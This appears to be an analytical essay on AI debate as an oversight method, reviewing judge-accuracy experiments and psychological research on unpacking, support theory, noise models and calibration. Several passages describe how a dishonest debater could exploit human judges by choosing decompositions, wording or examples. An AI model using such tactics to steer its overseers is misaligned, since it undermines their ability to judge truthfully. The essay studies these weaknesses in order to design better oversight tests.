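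After the debate, 57.6% of the 92 judges chose the true statement. Nineteen had switched from the false statement to the true one and four had switched the other way, a significant change (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After consultancy, accuracy was 48.8%, slightly lower than before, but the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In the debate group, it rose from 58 to 68.

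The contrast is weaker than it looks from these figures. The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points above the consultancy group's, and a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.25.

Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and their accuracy improved less. It rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among those who would then talk with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among those who would then talk with two AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen. The benefit is still real, since more than twice as many people moved to the true answer as away from it.

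A false general belief about the topic is a source of systematic error when judges share it. In the main condition, judges with such a belief improved the most, with accuracy rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while grounded judges rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Most of the judges who started with the false belief were still wrong after the debate.

#### Did the correction carry over?

In a separate condition, 89 judges read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair from the same topic. On the topic of supersonic travel, for example, judges who had read about American policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected their understanding of the topic, they should have done better on the new question too.

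Accuracy was 50.6% on the original pair before the debate and 58.4% on the new pair afterwards. The gain wasn't significant, and the 95% interval for the final figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The paper suggests that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate condition. But the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the correction may have carried over fully or hardly at all.

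#### Voting and discussion

The highest accuracy in the study came from simulated group votes. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and calculated how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028).

A simple majority vote was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence added only two correct groups out of 72 each time. Among groups in which most members had a false general belief, only 44.4% reached the right answer even with weighted votes.

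Discussion between judges didn't improve their accuracy. After they talked the debate over for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Judges' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. In a pool of judges who had read debates, accuracy was about 61% overall and 75% among those who reported a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of the judges were that confident.

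The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, and no domain expert checked them. They point out that the debaters argued for fixed statements. A debater free to choose its own falsehood could look for one people are especially likely to believe, so these figures describe average cases.

### What a final verdict leaves out

| Experiment | Judges' starting point | After consultancy | After debate |
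|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Near 50%, no prior view | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% with no help | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, main debate condition | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

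Together, the experiments are decent evidence that people judge better with two opposed advocates than with one advocate who may be lying. The two experiments with the highest accuracy used practised judges and quotations the judges could trust. Khan and colleagues expect debate to depend on such evidence, because without it a debater could invent another version of the story. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, so it's unclear from the table how much the quotations contributed.

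These percentages measure how accurately judges decided debates from whole transcripts, not how often they would err on leaf questions, the small questions at the bottom of a recursive debate. An accuracy of 88% would be far too low there, because even 1% of wrong answers can do serious damage. A single leaf question might be far easier to judge than a whole transcript, but it might also be harder if trained debaters picked it for being confusing.

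A judge can also reach the correct verdict while misjudging the subclaims. Suppose a debater claims that a function returns the right value, which requires two steps to be correct, but only the first is. A judge who believes that only the second is correct will still rightly conclude that the claim is false. That verdict would count as a success in these experiments. In a recursive debate, the honest debater would attack the second step, the judge would see nothing wrong with it, and the false claim would stand.

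*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that before the debates, only 67% of participants' specific answers matched their general belief about the topic. For instance, someone might say that supersonic aircraft exist and then choose a statement that makes sense only if they don't. This hints that people's beliefs are only loosely consistent, but many of these answers were probably guesses, and the experiment wasn't designed to test consistency.

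Wrong verdicts are also hard to interpret, because they don't show which assumption failed. Michael and colleagues investigated this most thoroughly, reading every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelling what had gone wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. A quarter ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other. One debate could have several labels, so the causes can't be separated completely, but the judge clearly wasn't responsible for all the mistakes. Only some of these failures bear on the proofs' assumptions about the human.

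All of these experiments except the OpenAI physics debates used free-form arguments or transcripts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original proposal is stricter, because its judge rules on only one component of the argument. The debaters also hadn't trained against the people who judged them. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a related gap between the experiments, which show that a supervisor can become more accurate, and the goal of training more truthful models.

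Guan and Hou (2026) implemented the recursive prover-estimator protocol in *When Debate Fails*, but with an AI judge in place of the human. They trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters as prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 answered the leaf questions by majority vote over several checks.

The training didn't work. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Subclaims strayed from the claims they were meant to support, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn. That may be right, but models this small often couldn't write a coherent decomposition, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A test of human judges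 at the leaves would need better subclaims, because a judge can't give a meaningful answer to a question unconnected to the argument.

The survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists prover-estimator debate as a theoretical proposal and mentions no trial of it with human judges.

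## Whether people's judgments of the parts add up to their judgment of the whole

The experiments with debate judges recorded a verdict on each debate, but they didn't show whether a judge would have reached the same verdict if the debater had broken the claim up differently. A judge who would do so has decomposition consistency. To put this in symbols, let J(c) be the judge's answer to a claim c. Suppose one debater would break a claim into c₁, …, cₙ and combine the answers by a rule f, while another would break the same claim into d₁, …, dₘ and combine the answers by a rule g. If both rules are valid, consistency requires

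f(J(c₁), …, J(cₙ)) = g(J(d₁), …, J(dₘ)).

If the judge can also answer the whole claim directly, that answer should match too.

If a judge's verdict depends on how a claim is split, the debater who splits it can choose the verdict, and training rewards debaters for learning which splits win. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, because they can make the same mistake however the claim is split.

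Psychologists have studied a closely related property since the 1970s. They ask people how probable an event is, ask the same people or others about its parts, and compare the answers. Under probability theory, if the parts don't overlap and together cover the event, their probabilities must sum to the probability of the event. Participants in these experiments give percentages, whereas a judge at a leaf question usually answers yes or no. But that answer depends on how strongly the judge believes the claim, and a list of the parts that raises that belief from 45% to 60% may well change the answer.

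### What people miss when a list is incomplete

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organize the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that fails to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. They asked college students to divide 100 imaginary failures among the branches. Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree with three of the six named branches missing.

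People who saw a pruned tree should have added the missing causes' share to "other". That share is easy to estimate from the answers of people who saw the full tree. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, along with those from a repeat of the study with professional car mechanics.

| Who judged | Branches missing | What "other" should have received | What it received |
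|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People who saw the shortened tree gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. Among the students, for example, the share of failures attributed to the battery rose from 26% to 43%. Every answer sheet added up to 100, as the instructions required, so checking a single judge's total would not have revealed the inconsistency. It appears only when comparing the answers of people who saw different trees.

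Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive as lay people, but the study's figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the students moved about a sixth of the missing share into "other", and the mechanics moved about two fifths. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust completely.

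Some of the shortfall may not be a mistake. A loose wire could count as a battery problem or an ignition problem, so a person who sees no ignition branch might reasonably assign it to the battery branch. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against the simpler one that people don't think of causes they can't see. They concluded that failing to think of causes is the general problem, and that ambiguous categories make it worse when the tree's designer can't remove them.

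Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. But presenting one branch as two made that cause seem more important. So a debater might gain more by listing a possibility separately than by describing it at length.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. They assume that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

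P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A₁ and A₂ are two separate possibilities that together make up A. In the version of the theory that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality describes the unpacking effect. Spelling out the parts may add support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or by making familiar ones more prominent. In one of Rottenstreich and Tversky's examples, about a criminal trial, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to the trial not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because the second description didn't make them think of a hung jury. The second inequality means that people find at least as much support when they assess the parts separately as when they assess them together in one question.

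The formula produces subadditivity, in which the parts sum to more than the whole. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes, and each has one unit of support when someone considers it by itself. A person asked about one outcome weighs it against "anything else". The other three would have three units of support if they were listed separately, but grouped together as "anything else" they have only two. The person therefore gives the outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If people do the same for all four outcomes, the probabilities total 133%.

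With only two outcomes, the formula gives s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)) for one and s(B)/(s(A) + s(B)) for the other, and these always sum to 100%. Support theory therefore predicts that judgments will sum to 100% for two-way splits and to more than 100% for finer ones. Tversky and Koehler report that their experiments confirmed this. They also found less subadditivity when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so a judge's estimates might come closer to adding up if the question is "in how many of 100 such cases?" instead of "how likely is it?"

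### Physicians and their patients

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the prediction on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who were all given the same description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" in the short list covers the same cases as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" in the long one, but it received 50% on average, while the matching items in the long list received a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis received 31% in the short list and 16% in the long one.

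The researchers then described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, which together covered everything that could happen to him.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
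| Survives more than ten years | 69% |

The four averages sum to 164%, with a 95% interval from 134% to 194%. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since every physician knows that a patient may live for five years or fifteen. Redelmeier and colleagues think that naming one stretch of time drew attention to it. Random noise in the answers can also push such totals above 100%, so the excess alone doesn't establish their explanation.

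The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that people overrate the chance of whatever they are asked about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and the other half for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. This fits support theory well and counts against the simpler explanation, although the comparison would be cleaner if the students and the specialists had come from the same population.

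In a last experiment, 148 medical students decided whether to order a brain scan for a woman with fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. This task is closer to what a debate judge does, because the students made a choice instead of giving a percentage. However, they may have taken the longer list as a hint from someone who knew more than they did.

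Lawyers show a similar tendency in their own field, so professional experience with argument evidently doesn't remove it. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found, in six studies covering injury claims, custody disputes and antitrust cases, that attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in greater detail.

### When spelling out the parts lowers the judgment

Unpacking doesn't always raise a judgment, which makes its effect harder for people who run debates to correct for. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students in Britain and the United States about cases like that of Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas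 or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions describe the same event, but tarantulas are a typical pet to hate and horses are an untypical one.

Across the cases, the plain description received an average of 56.2%. Adding a typical example barely changed the average (57.3%), but adding an untypical one lowered it to 44.6%. Students who instead memorized a list of words that included the example, and then judged the plain description, gave about 55% whether the example was typical or untypical. So an untypical example lowered the average only when it was part of the question.

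In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues again found that listing typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, while listing untypical ones lowered it. They suggest that people interpret a category in terms of its typical members, so "death from disease" makes them think of the most common fatal diseases. "Death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" makes them think of less common causes instead, and the judged probability falls, even though the description still includes every disease. Support theory in its original form can't explain this, since it doesn't allow listing examples to reduce support.

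Researchers have since found other ways that listing examples affects probability judgments. According to Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, spelling out details that people already have in mind can make an event seem more complicated and therefore less likely. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report four experiments with 1,115 participants, in which people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse than when they were similar. For instance, people thought an Italian businessman more likely to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The researchers had matched the cities for typicality and for how likely a visit seemed. In the pilot experiment, people gave the description with no examples a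 probability between those of the other two.

Most of these reversals come from a single question that mentions a few examples and then a catch-all. The physicians' total of 164% came from separate questions about each part, which is closer to a debate, where each subclaim in a decomposition gets its own answer. But people's separate judgments of the parts can also sum to less than 100%, under conditions that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*.

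The disagreement over whether listing examples raises or lowers judgments matters a great deal for support theory, but either result is a problem for debate because the judge's answer depends on which examples are listed. A debater who can raise judgments with some examples and lower them with others would be harder to guard against than one who can only raise them.

### Claims that need every step to hold

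So far the whole has been true if any one of its parts is true, but a proof or a plan succeeds only if every step does. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and the judge gives each step a 95% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the argument is more likely to be wrong than right.

When people directly judge the chance that several things will all happen, they tend to overestimate it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which 50% were red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. They also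 preferred the first bet to one that paid out if at least one of seven draws was red from a bag in which 10% were red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these choices to people starting from the probability of a single draw and not adjusting it far enough. They expected the same habit to make people too optimistic about plans with many steps, and to make them underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail because one of its components does.

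The bets are good evidence for the direction of the error but not for its size. Someone could prefer the seven draws after overestimating their chance by only a few points, so we can't infer from the experiment whether a judge would give the 20-step argument 40% or 80%. The steps of a real argument are also seldom independent, as the draws were by design. If each of the 20 steps has a 95% chance of holding, but all rest on one assumption and fail together, the chance that all hold is also 95%. If exactly one step must fail, and each is equally likely to fail, every step still has a 95% chance of holding but the argument is certain to be wrong.

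A judge who gives each step 95% and the whole argument 70% may be coherent. An experimenter could test for inconsistency by asking the judge for the chance that the first step holds, then the chance that the second holds if the first does, and so on. If the judge is coherent, the product of those answers will equal the chance they give the whole argument, whether or not the steps are independent.

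Yes-or-no answers can also make an unbiased judge's verdicts on the parts conflict with their verdict on the whole. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps and a judge is 95% sure of each. The judge says yes to every step, so the rule "the argument is right if every step is right" returns yes. But the judge should say no to the whole argument, because the probability that all 20 steps are right is only about 36%. This can't happen in the debate theorems, which define the human's answers at the leaves as correct. It can happen with any real judge who is less than certain, so an experiment that compares yes-or-no verdicts will find some inconsistency even in people whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

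### Which debater gains

None of these experiments involved trained debaters, and most asked for probabilities of everyday or medical events, so applying their results to debate takes some inference. In a debate, Alice might argue that a hospital can safely move its patient records to a new computer system over one weekend, while Bob argues that it can't.

Bob would probably gain by listing ways the move could fail, such as a corrupted backup, a password system that locks out the night staff or a supplier who doesn't answer the phone. The results from the physicians suggest that if the judge assesses these one by one, the estimates will add up to more than the judge's estimate for "something goes wrong". The list should work best if it includes plausible failures that the judge hadn't thought of, preferably of different kinds. Far-fetched ones might backfire, as the horses did in Sarah's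 case.

A longer list may not help Bob much, though. In Tenney, Cleary and Spellman's *Unpacking the doubt in 'beyond a reasonable doubt'*, participants read a fictional murder trial in which the defence attorney sometimes described other people who could have committed the crime. Naming one alternative suspect greatly reduced guilty verdicts, but naming two or three had little more effect than naming one. Of these studies, this one is the closest to a debate, because an advocate supplied the alternatives and the participants gave a verdict.

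Alice would rather keep the claim whole. Stated as "the move will go smoothly," it includes no mention of possible failures, and people tend to be too optimistic about a chain of steps when they judge it as one event. But she can also gain by splitting the move into 20 steps and asking for a yes or no on each. The judge finds every step likely and says yes 20 times, so the combined verdict is that the plan will work. Whether splitting a claim helps its defender or its critic therefore depends on whether the pieces are steps that must succeed or ways to fail, and on whether the judge answers with probabilities or with yes and no.

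The bias doesn't consistently favour the truth either. The students who saw a pruned fault tree had overlooked real causes, and a debater who named those causes would have helped them. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis for this reason. But in the heart-attack case, every group of physicians gave its outcome a higher probability than the published frequencies supported, so drawing attention to one outcome made the judgments worse. An experiment needs questions with known answers to tell helpful reminders from misleading ones.

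An opponent could in principle undo much of this by unpacking the other side of the question. In support theory, unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A just as unpacking A raises it. If Bob lists failures, Alice can list the safeguards against them. Debaters can do this in a free-form debate, but the recursive protocols are less flexible. In Li and colleagues' game, for instance, only Alice breaks up the claim, and Bob can't offer a rival list.

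This makes the human check on the decomposition especially important. Suppose Alice proposes the rule that the move is safe if the backup, the passwords and the network all work. The rule is invalid if the move can also fail in other ways, and Li and colleagues' soundness guarantee requires people to reject it. The fault-tree results suggest that people are poor at noticing such gaps on their own. They may do much better once someone points out the gap, since the students who saw the missing branches attributed between 39% and 53% of all failures to them. Letting Bob name one missing branch before the judge accepts a rule might therefore remove much of the risk of accepting an invalid one, though he could also name branches that hardly matter.

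## Separating noise from bias in judgments that do not add up

When a judge's verdicts on the parts of a claim don't match their verdict on the whole, the remedy depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A debate protocol can average out random error by repeating the question or using more judges. The UK AISI post on the subject points out that getting around a systematic error requires different questions.

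Psychologists disagree about which kind of error stops probability judgments from adding up. In the best-known explanation based on noise, random slips produce an error that averaging can't remove, which is awkward for debate.

### How random slips produce a fixed excess

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the ordinary rules of probability but have an unreliable memory. To judge how often it rains, a person goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. With some small probability d, they misread a day, counting a dry one as rainy or a rainy one as dry. Let P be the true share of rainy days in memory. The person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of the rainy days and wrongly adds a fraction d of the dry ones, so the expected judgment is

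(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.05, people's estimates average 5% for an event that never happens, 95% for one that is certain, and 50% for one with an even chance. People are as likely to miscount an instance as a non-instance, but a rare event has many more non-instances to miscount, so the errors don't cancel.

Now split an event into q parts that can't happen together and whose true probabilities sum to P. Each judgment of a part brings its own d, so the judgments of the parts sum to (1 − 2d)P + qd. The judgment of the whole is (1 − 2d)P + d. The difference is

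(q − 1)d.

For ten parts and d = 0.05, the excess is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. If the true probability is 60%, the average judgment of the whole is 59%, and the average judgments of the parts sum to 104%.

Averaging doesn't remove the difference, because the noise is inside each judgment. If someone answered all eleven questions a thousand times, the variation between occasions would average out, but the expected values would still differ by 0.45. Averaging over a thousand people with the same d would give the same result. For a debate protocol, this is a systematic error, even though its cause is random.

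The same slips have the opposite effect on a claim that needs every step to hold. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each 99% likely if the earlier ones hold, making the whole argument 82% likely. If the judge's average answer for each step is 94.1%, as the formula gives for d = 0.05, the product of the 20 answers is about 30%, while the judge's direct estimate of the whole averages 79%. (This assumes that "if" questions are pulled towards 50% as much as other questions, which is disputed.) So when judges answer with probabilities, misreading favours the critic both by inflating the total for a list of ways to fail and by lowering the product for a chain of steps. It also keeps judges' average answers from reaching very high confidence, such as the 99% that Barnes and Christiano's honest physics argument often needed at a leaf question.

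### The evidence for the noise model

Costello and Watts tested the model with a sum in which the noise should cancel:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

In probability theory, this sum is zero for any two events. It adds two judgments and subtracts two, so the four d's cancel, and the sum computed from people's answers should also average zero, even though each answer is off.

In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases they rated "A and B" as more probable than one of the two events alone, which cannot be correct. In the second experiment, with 66 students, Costello and Watts also tested sums in which one or two d's should be left over, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A). The four sums with one d left over averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and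 the two sums with two left over averaged 48.7 and 52.7. These averages fit the model well, but they imply that people misread about one instance in four. At that rate, splitting a claim into three parts would add 50 points.

The model also fits the judgments of physicians who estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes of a heart attack. When four outcomes cover every possibility, the model predicts that their probabilities will total 1 + 2d, or 150% when d is 0.25. The physicians' total was 164%, and the prediction is within the margin of error. For two outcomes the model predicts 100%, close to the medical students' 99%. Misreading could therefore produce these results without the unpacking effect that support theory describes.

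### The evidence against it

The addition test is less decisive than it looks. In the second experiment, the main sum averaged −3.9 and another sum that should also have been zero averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two and reported an average of −0.01, but each is more than three standard errors from zero if the answers were independent. Their later version of the model allows extra noise, Δd, in judgments of "and" and "or". The sum then equals 2Δd × (P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is zero only when the two probabilities total 100%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) point out in *The Bayesian Sampler* that the sum deviates predictably for individual pairs of events, which the extra noise would explain.

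People could also pass the test without following probability theory at all. Suppose someone judges both "A and B" and "A or B" by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower one for "and" and on the higher one for "or". For events at 30% and 70%, the answers are 38% and 62%. Both are impossible, since "and" can't exceed 30% and "or" can't be below 70%, but they sum to 100%, as the original probabilities do, so the test gives exactly zero. Costello and Watts's claim that no account based on rules of thumb could explain the cancellation is therefore too strong.

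*Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) uses experimental findings to challenge the model's explanation of why people rate "A and B" as more probable than A. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that theories of this kind usually take for granted that people's judgments vary enough to produce the biases.

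For debate, the most troublesome evidence comes from cases like that of Sarah and her stuffed animals, where mentioning an atypical example lowered the average judgment from 56% to 45%. In the noise model, a judgment depends only on which remembered instances belong to the event, so the wording shouldn't matter. Extra noise from the longer description could pull the average towards 50%, but not below it. At least some of the failure to add up therefore comes from what the description brings to mind, which a debater can influence by choosing the wording.

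### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues derive nearly the same formula from a sensible habit instead of a faulty memory. In their model, a person recalls or imagines N instances and counts the S in which the event happens. Reporting S/N would be rash when N is small, since one success in one try would give 100%. The person therefore acts as if they had also seen β extra successes and β extra failures, and reports

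(S + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, one success in one try gives a judgment of two thirds. The average judgment is again (1 − 2d)P + d, but now d = β/(N + 2β). If β = 1 and N = 18, d is 0.05, so the judgments of ten parts again add up to 0.45 more than the judgment of the whole.

Giving judges more time might reduce the excess or might have no effect, depending on which model is right. In the Bayesian sampler, d is smaller when a judge considers more instances. If N rises from 18 to 98, d falls to 0.01 and the ten-part excess falls to 0.09. In the noise model, searching more of memory makes answers steadier but does not change d. An experimenter could vary the time judges are given and see whether the excess changes.

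To tell the models apart, Zhu and colleagues asked students questions such as how likely frost is if the day is icy, repeating each question three times. For two pairs of closely related descriptions, seven of the eight sums that the noise model predicts will be zero deviated from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. For less closely related pairs, the sums did not clearly favor either model. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 of 59 students in one experiment and 52 of 84 in the other. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers and allowed large samples, its advantage disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other.

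In a larger study, *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) analysed 78 judgments that each of 1,162 Americans made just before the 2020 presidential election. The result of the addition test was again consistent with zero. But people's probabilities that Biden and that Trump would win the same state tended to sum to more than 100%, which neither model predicts. A pull towards 50% can't cause this, because it raises one answer as much as it lowers the other. Unlike the medical students, these participants seem to have overrated the probability of whatever they were asked about.

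Huang and colleagues propose a model that combines probability rules from quantum theory with a response stage that can drift towards high answers. It fitted 66% of the participants better than the Bayesian sampler did. A version without the quantum rules scored almost as well overall, so most of the improvement probably came from the response stage. On the earlier weather data, the new model and the Bayesian sampler performed about equally well.

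These participants answered quickly and online, so careful debate judges may do better. Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made fewer errors of this kind. People who run debates should still ask judges about both a claim and its negation, because a judge who tends to favour whichever claim is shown gives an advantage to the debater who words the claim.

### A test for debate judges

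An experimenter doesn't have to settle which model is right. Judges can assess the same claim as a whole, through one decomposition, through another, and then again in each of these forms with nothing changed. The unchanged repeats show how much a verdict varies by chance. For each form, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between a judge's two verdicts. If V₁ and V₂ are the verdicts through the two decompositions, then

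inconsistency² = average of (V₁ − V₂)² − noise variance₁ − noise variance₂.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points for each decomposition, and the root-mean-square difference between the two verdicts is 20 points. The inconsistency is √(400 − 64 − 64), or about 16 points. Noise alone would have been enough to explain a difference of 11 points.

The repeats have to cover each decomposition as well as the whole claim, because a verdict built from ten answers contains the noise of all ten. They also have to be far enough apart for judges to forget their earlier answers. A judge who remembers an answer will repeat it, which makes the noise look too small and the inconsistency too large. According to *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, answers vary substantially when people judge the same question again with no new information, so an experimenter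 who left out the repeats would mistake much ordinary variation for inconsistency.

This calculation correctly counts the (q − 1)d excess as inconsistency, because averaging won't remove it. The experimenter can look for the cause by varying the number of parts. In the noise model, the total over ten parts exceeds the total over four parts by 6d, and two different lists of four have the same total. If two lists of equal length give different totals, the judges are responding to the lists' content. An experimenter who knows d could subtract the excess due to length, but has no such simple correction for the effect of content.

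The judges in this test have to be people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the election questions along with descriptions of the original participants to imitate. Its probabilities for the two candidates summed to almost exactly 100%. An AI judge like this would not show the inconsistency that the test is meant to measure.

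### The decomposition a dishonest debater would choose

Averaging over decompositions can hide the problem. Suppose a claim is false, and judges give it 30% through each of four valid decompositions and 70% through a fifth. A dishonest debater who chooses how to split the claim will always use the fifth, and the judges will accept the claim even though their mean verdict is only 38%. The relevant figure for a false claim is therefore the highest verdict that any valid decomposition produces. For a true claim, it is the lowest, if the critic can choose the split.

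Picking the highest of several noisy verdicts tends to overstate the true effect of that decomposition. If five decompositions were equally favourable and the noise had a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest verdict would still be about 9 points above their true level on average. The repeats solve this too, because the experimenter can use the first round to find the most favourable decomposition and the second to measure it. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what a trained debater could achieve, since the debater may find a sixth decomposition that works better.

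### When judges answer yes or no

At a leaf question, the judge usually says yes or no, so a small pull towards 50% may do no harm. If the judge says yes whenever the probability seems to be above 50%, the pull doesn't move the average judgment across that threshold. It can move the average across a stricter one. When d is 0.05, a judge who should give a claim 93% will give it 88.7% on average, and will usually reject it if the threshold is 90%.

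Comparing decompositions still works when verdicts are yes or no. If a judge says yes with probability p₁ through one decomposition and p₂ through another, verdicts from the two disagree more often than repeated verdicts through the same decomposition do, by an average of (p₁ − p₂)². For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6, repeats disagree 33% of the time on average and the two decompositions disagree 42% of the time, a difference of 0.3², or 9 percentage points.

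A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how confident a judge is. The verdict stays the same if the judge moves from 55% to 95%, but reverses if they move from 49% to 51%. As *Noise in Cognition* explains, very different kinds of noise can also look alike in two-way choices, so a pilot study should collect probabilities as well, even if the final protocol won't use them.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter takes a majority vote on each step or on complete runs. Suppose all 20 steps of an argument are right, and judges independently recognise each one 95% of the time. All 20 answers are yes in only 36% of runs, so a majority vote over complete runs will usually reject the argument, and adding runs makes rejection more likely. If five judges vote on each step and the experimenter combines the 20 majorities, the argument passes about 98% of the time. On a step that most judges get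 wrong, though, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely.

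## Whether people's confidence in subclaims matches how often they are true

A judge could reach the same verdict through every decomposition and still be far too confident in the subclaims. A judge who assigns a 90% probability to each of many subclaims is calibrated at that level if 90% of them are true, and overconfident if only 70% are.

Let p(x) be the probability the judge gives to subclaim x, and let y be 1 if x is true and 0 if it is false. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define perfect calibration as

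E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the judge uses.

A judge is calibrated on a set of subclaims if, among those to which the judge gives probability v, a share v is true. The same person can be calibrated on one set and badly overconfident on another.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true subclaims than to false ones. To see how these differ from calibration, suppose three judges rate the same 100 subclaims, of which 70 are true. Dana gives each subclaim a 70% probability of being true. Eli gives 90% to 50 subclaims, of which 45 are true, and 50% to the rest, of which 25 are true. Fay splits the subclaims into the same two groups as Eli but gives 100% to the first group and 70% to the second.

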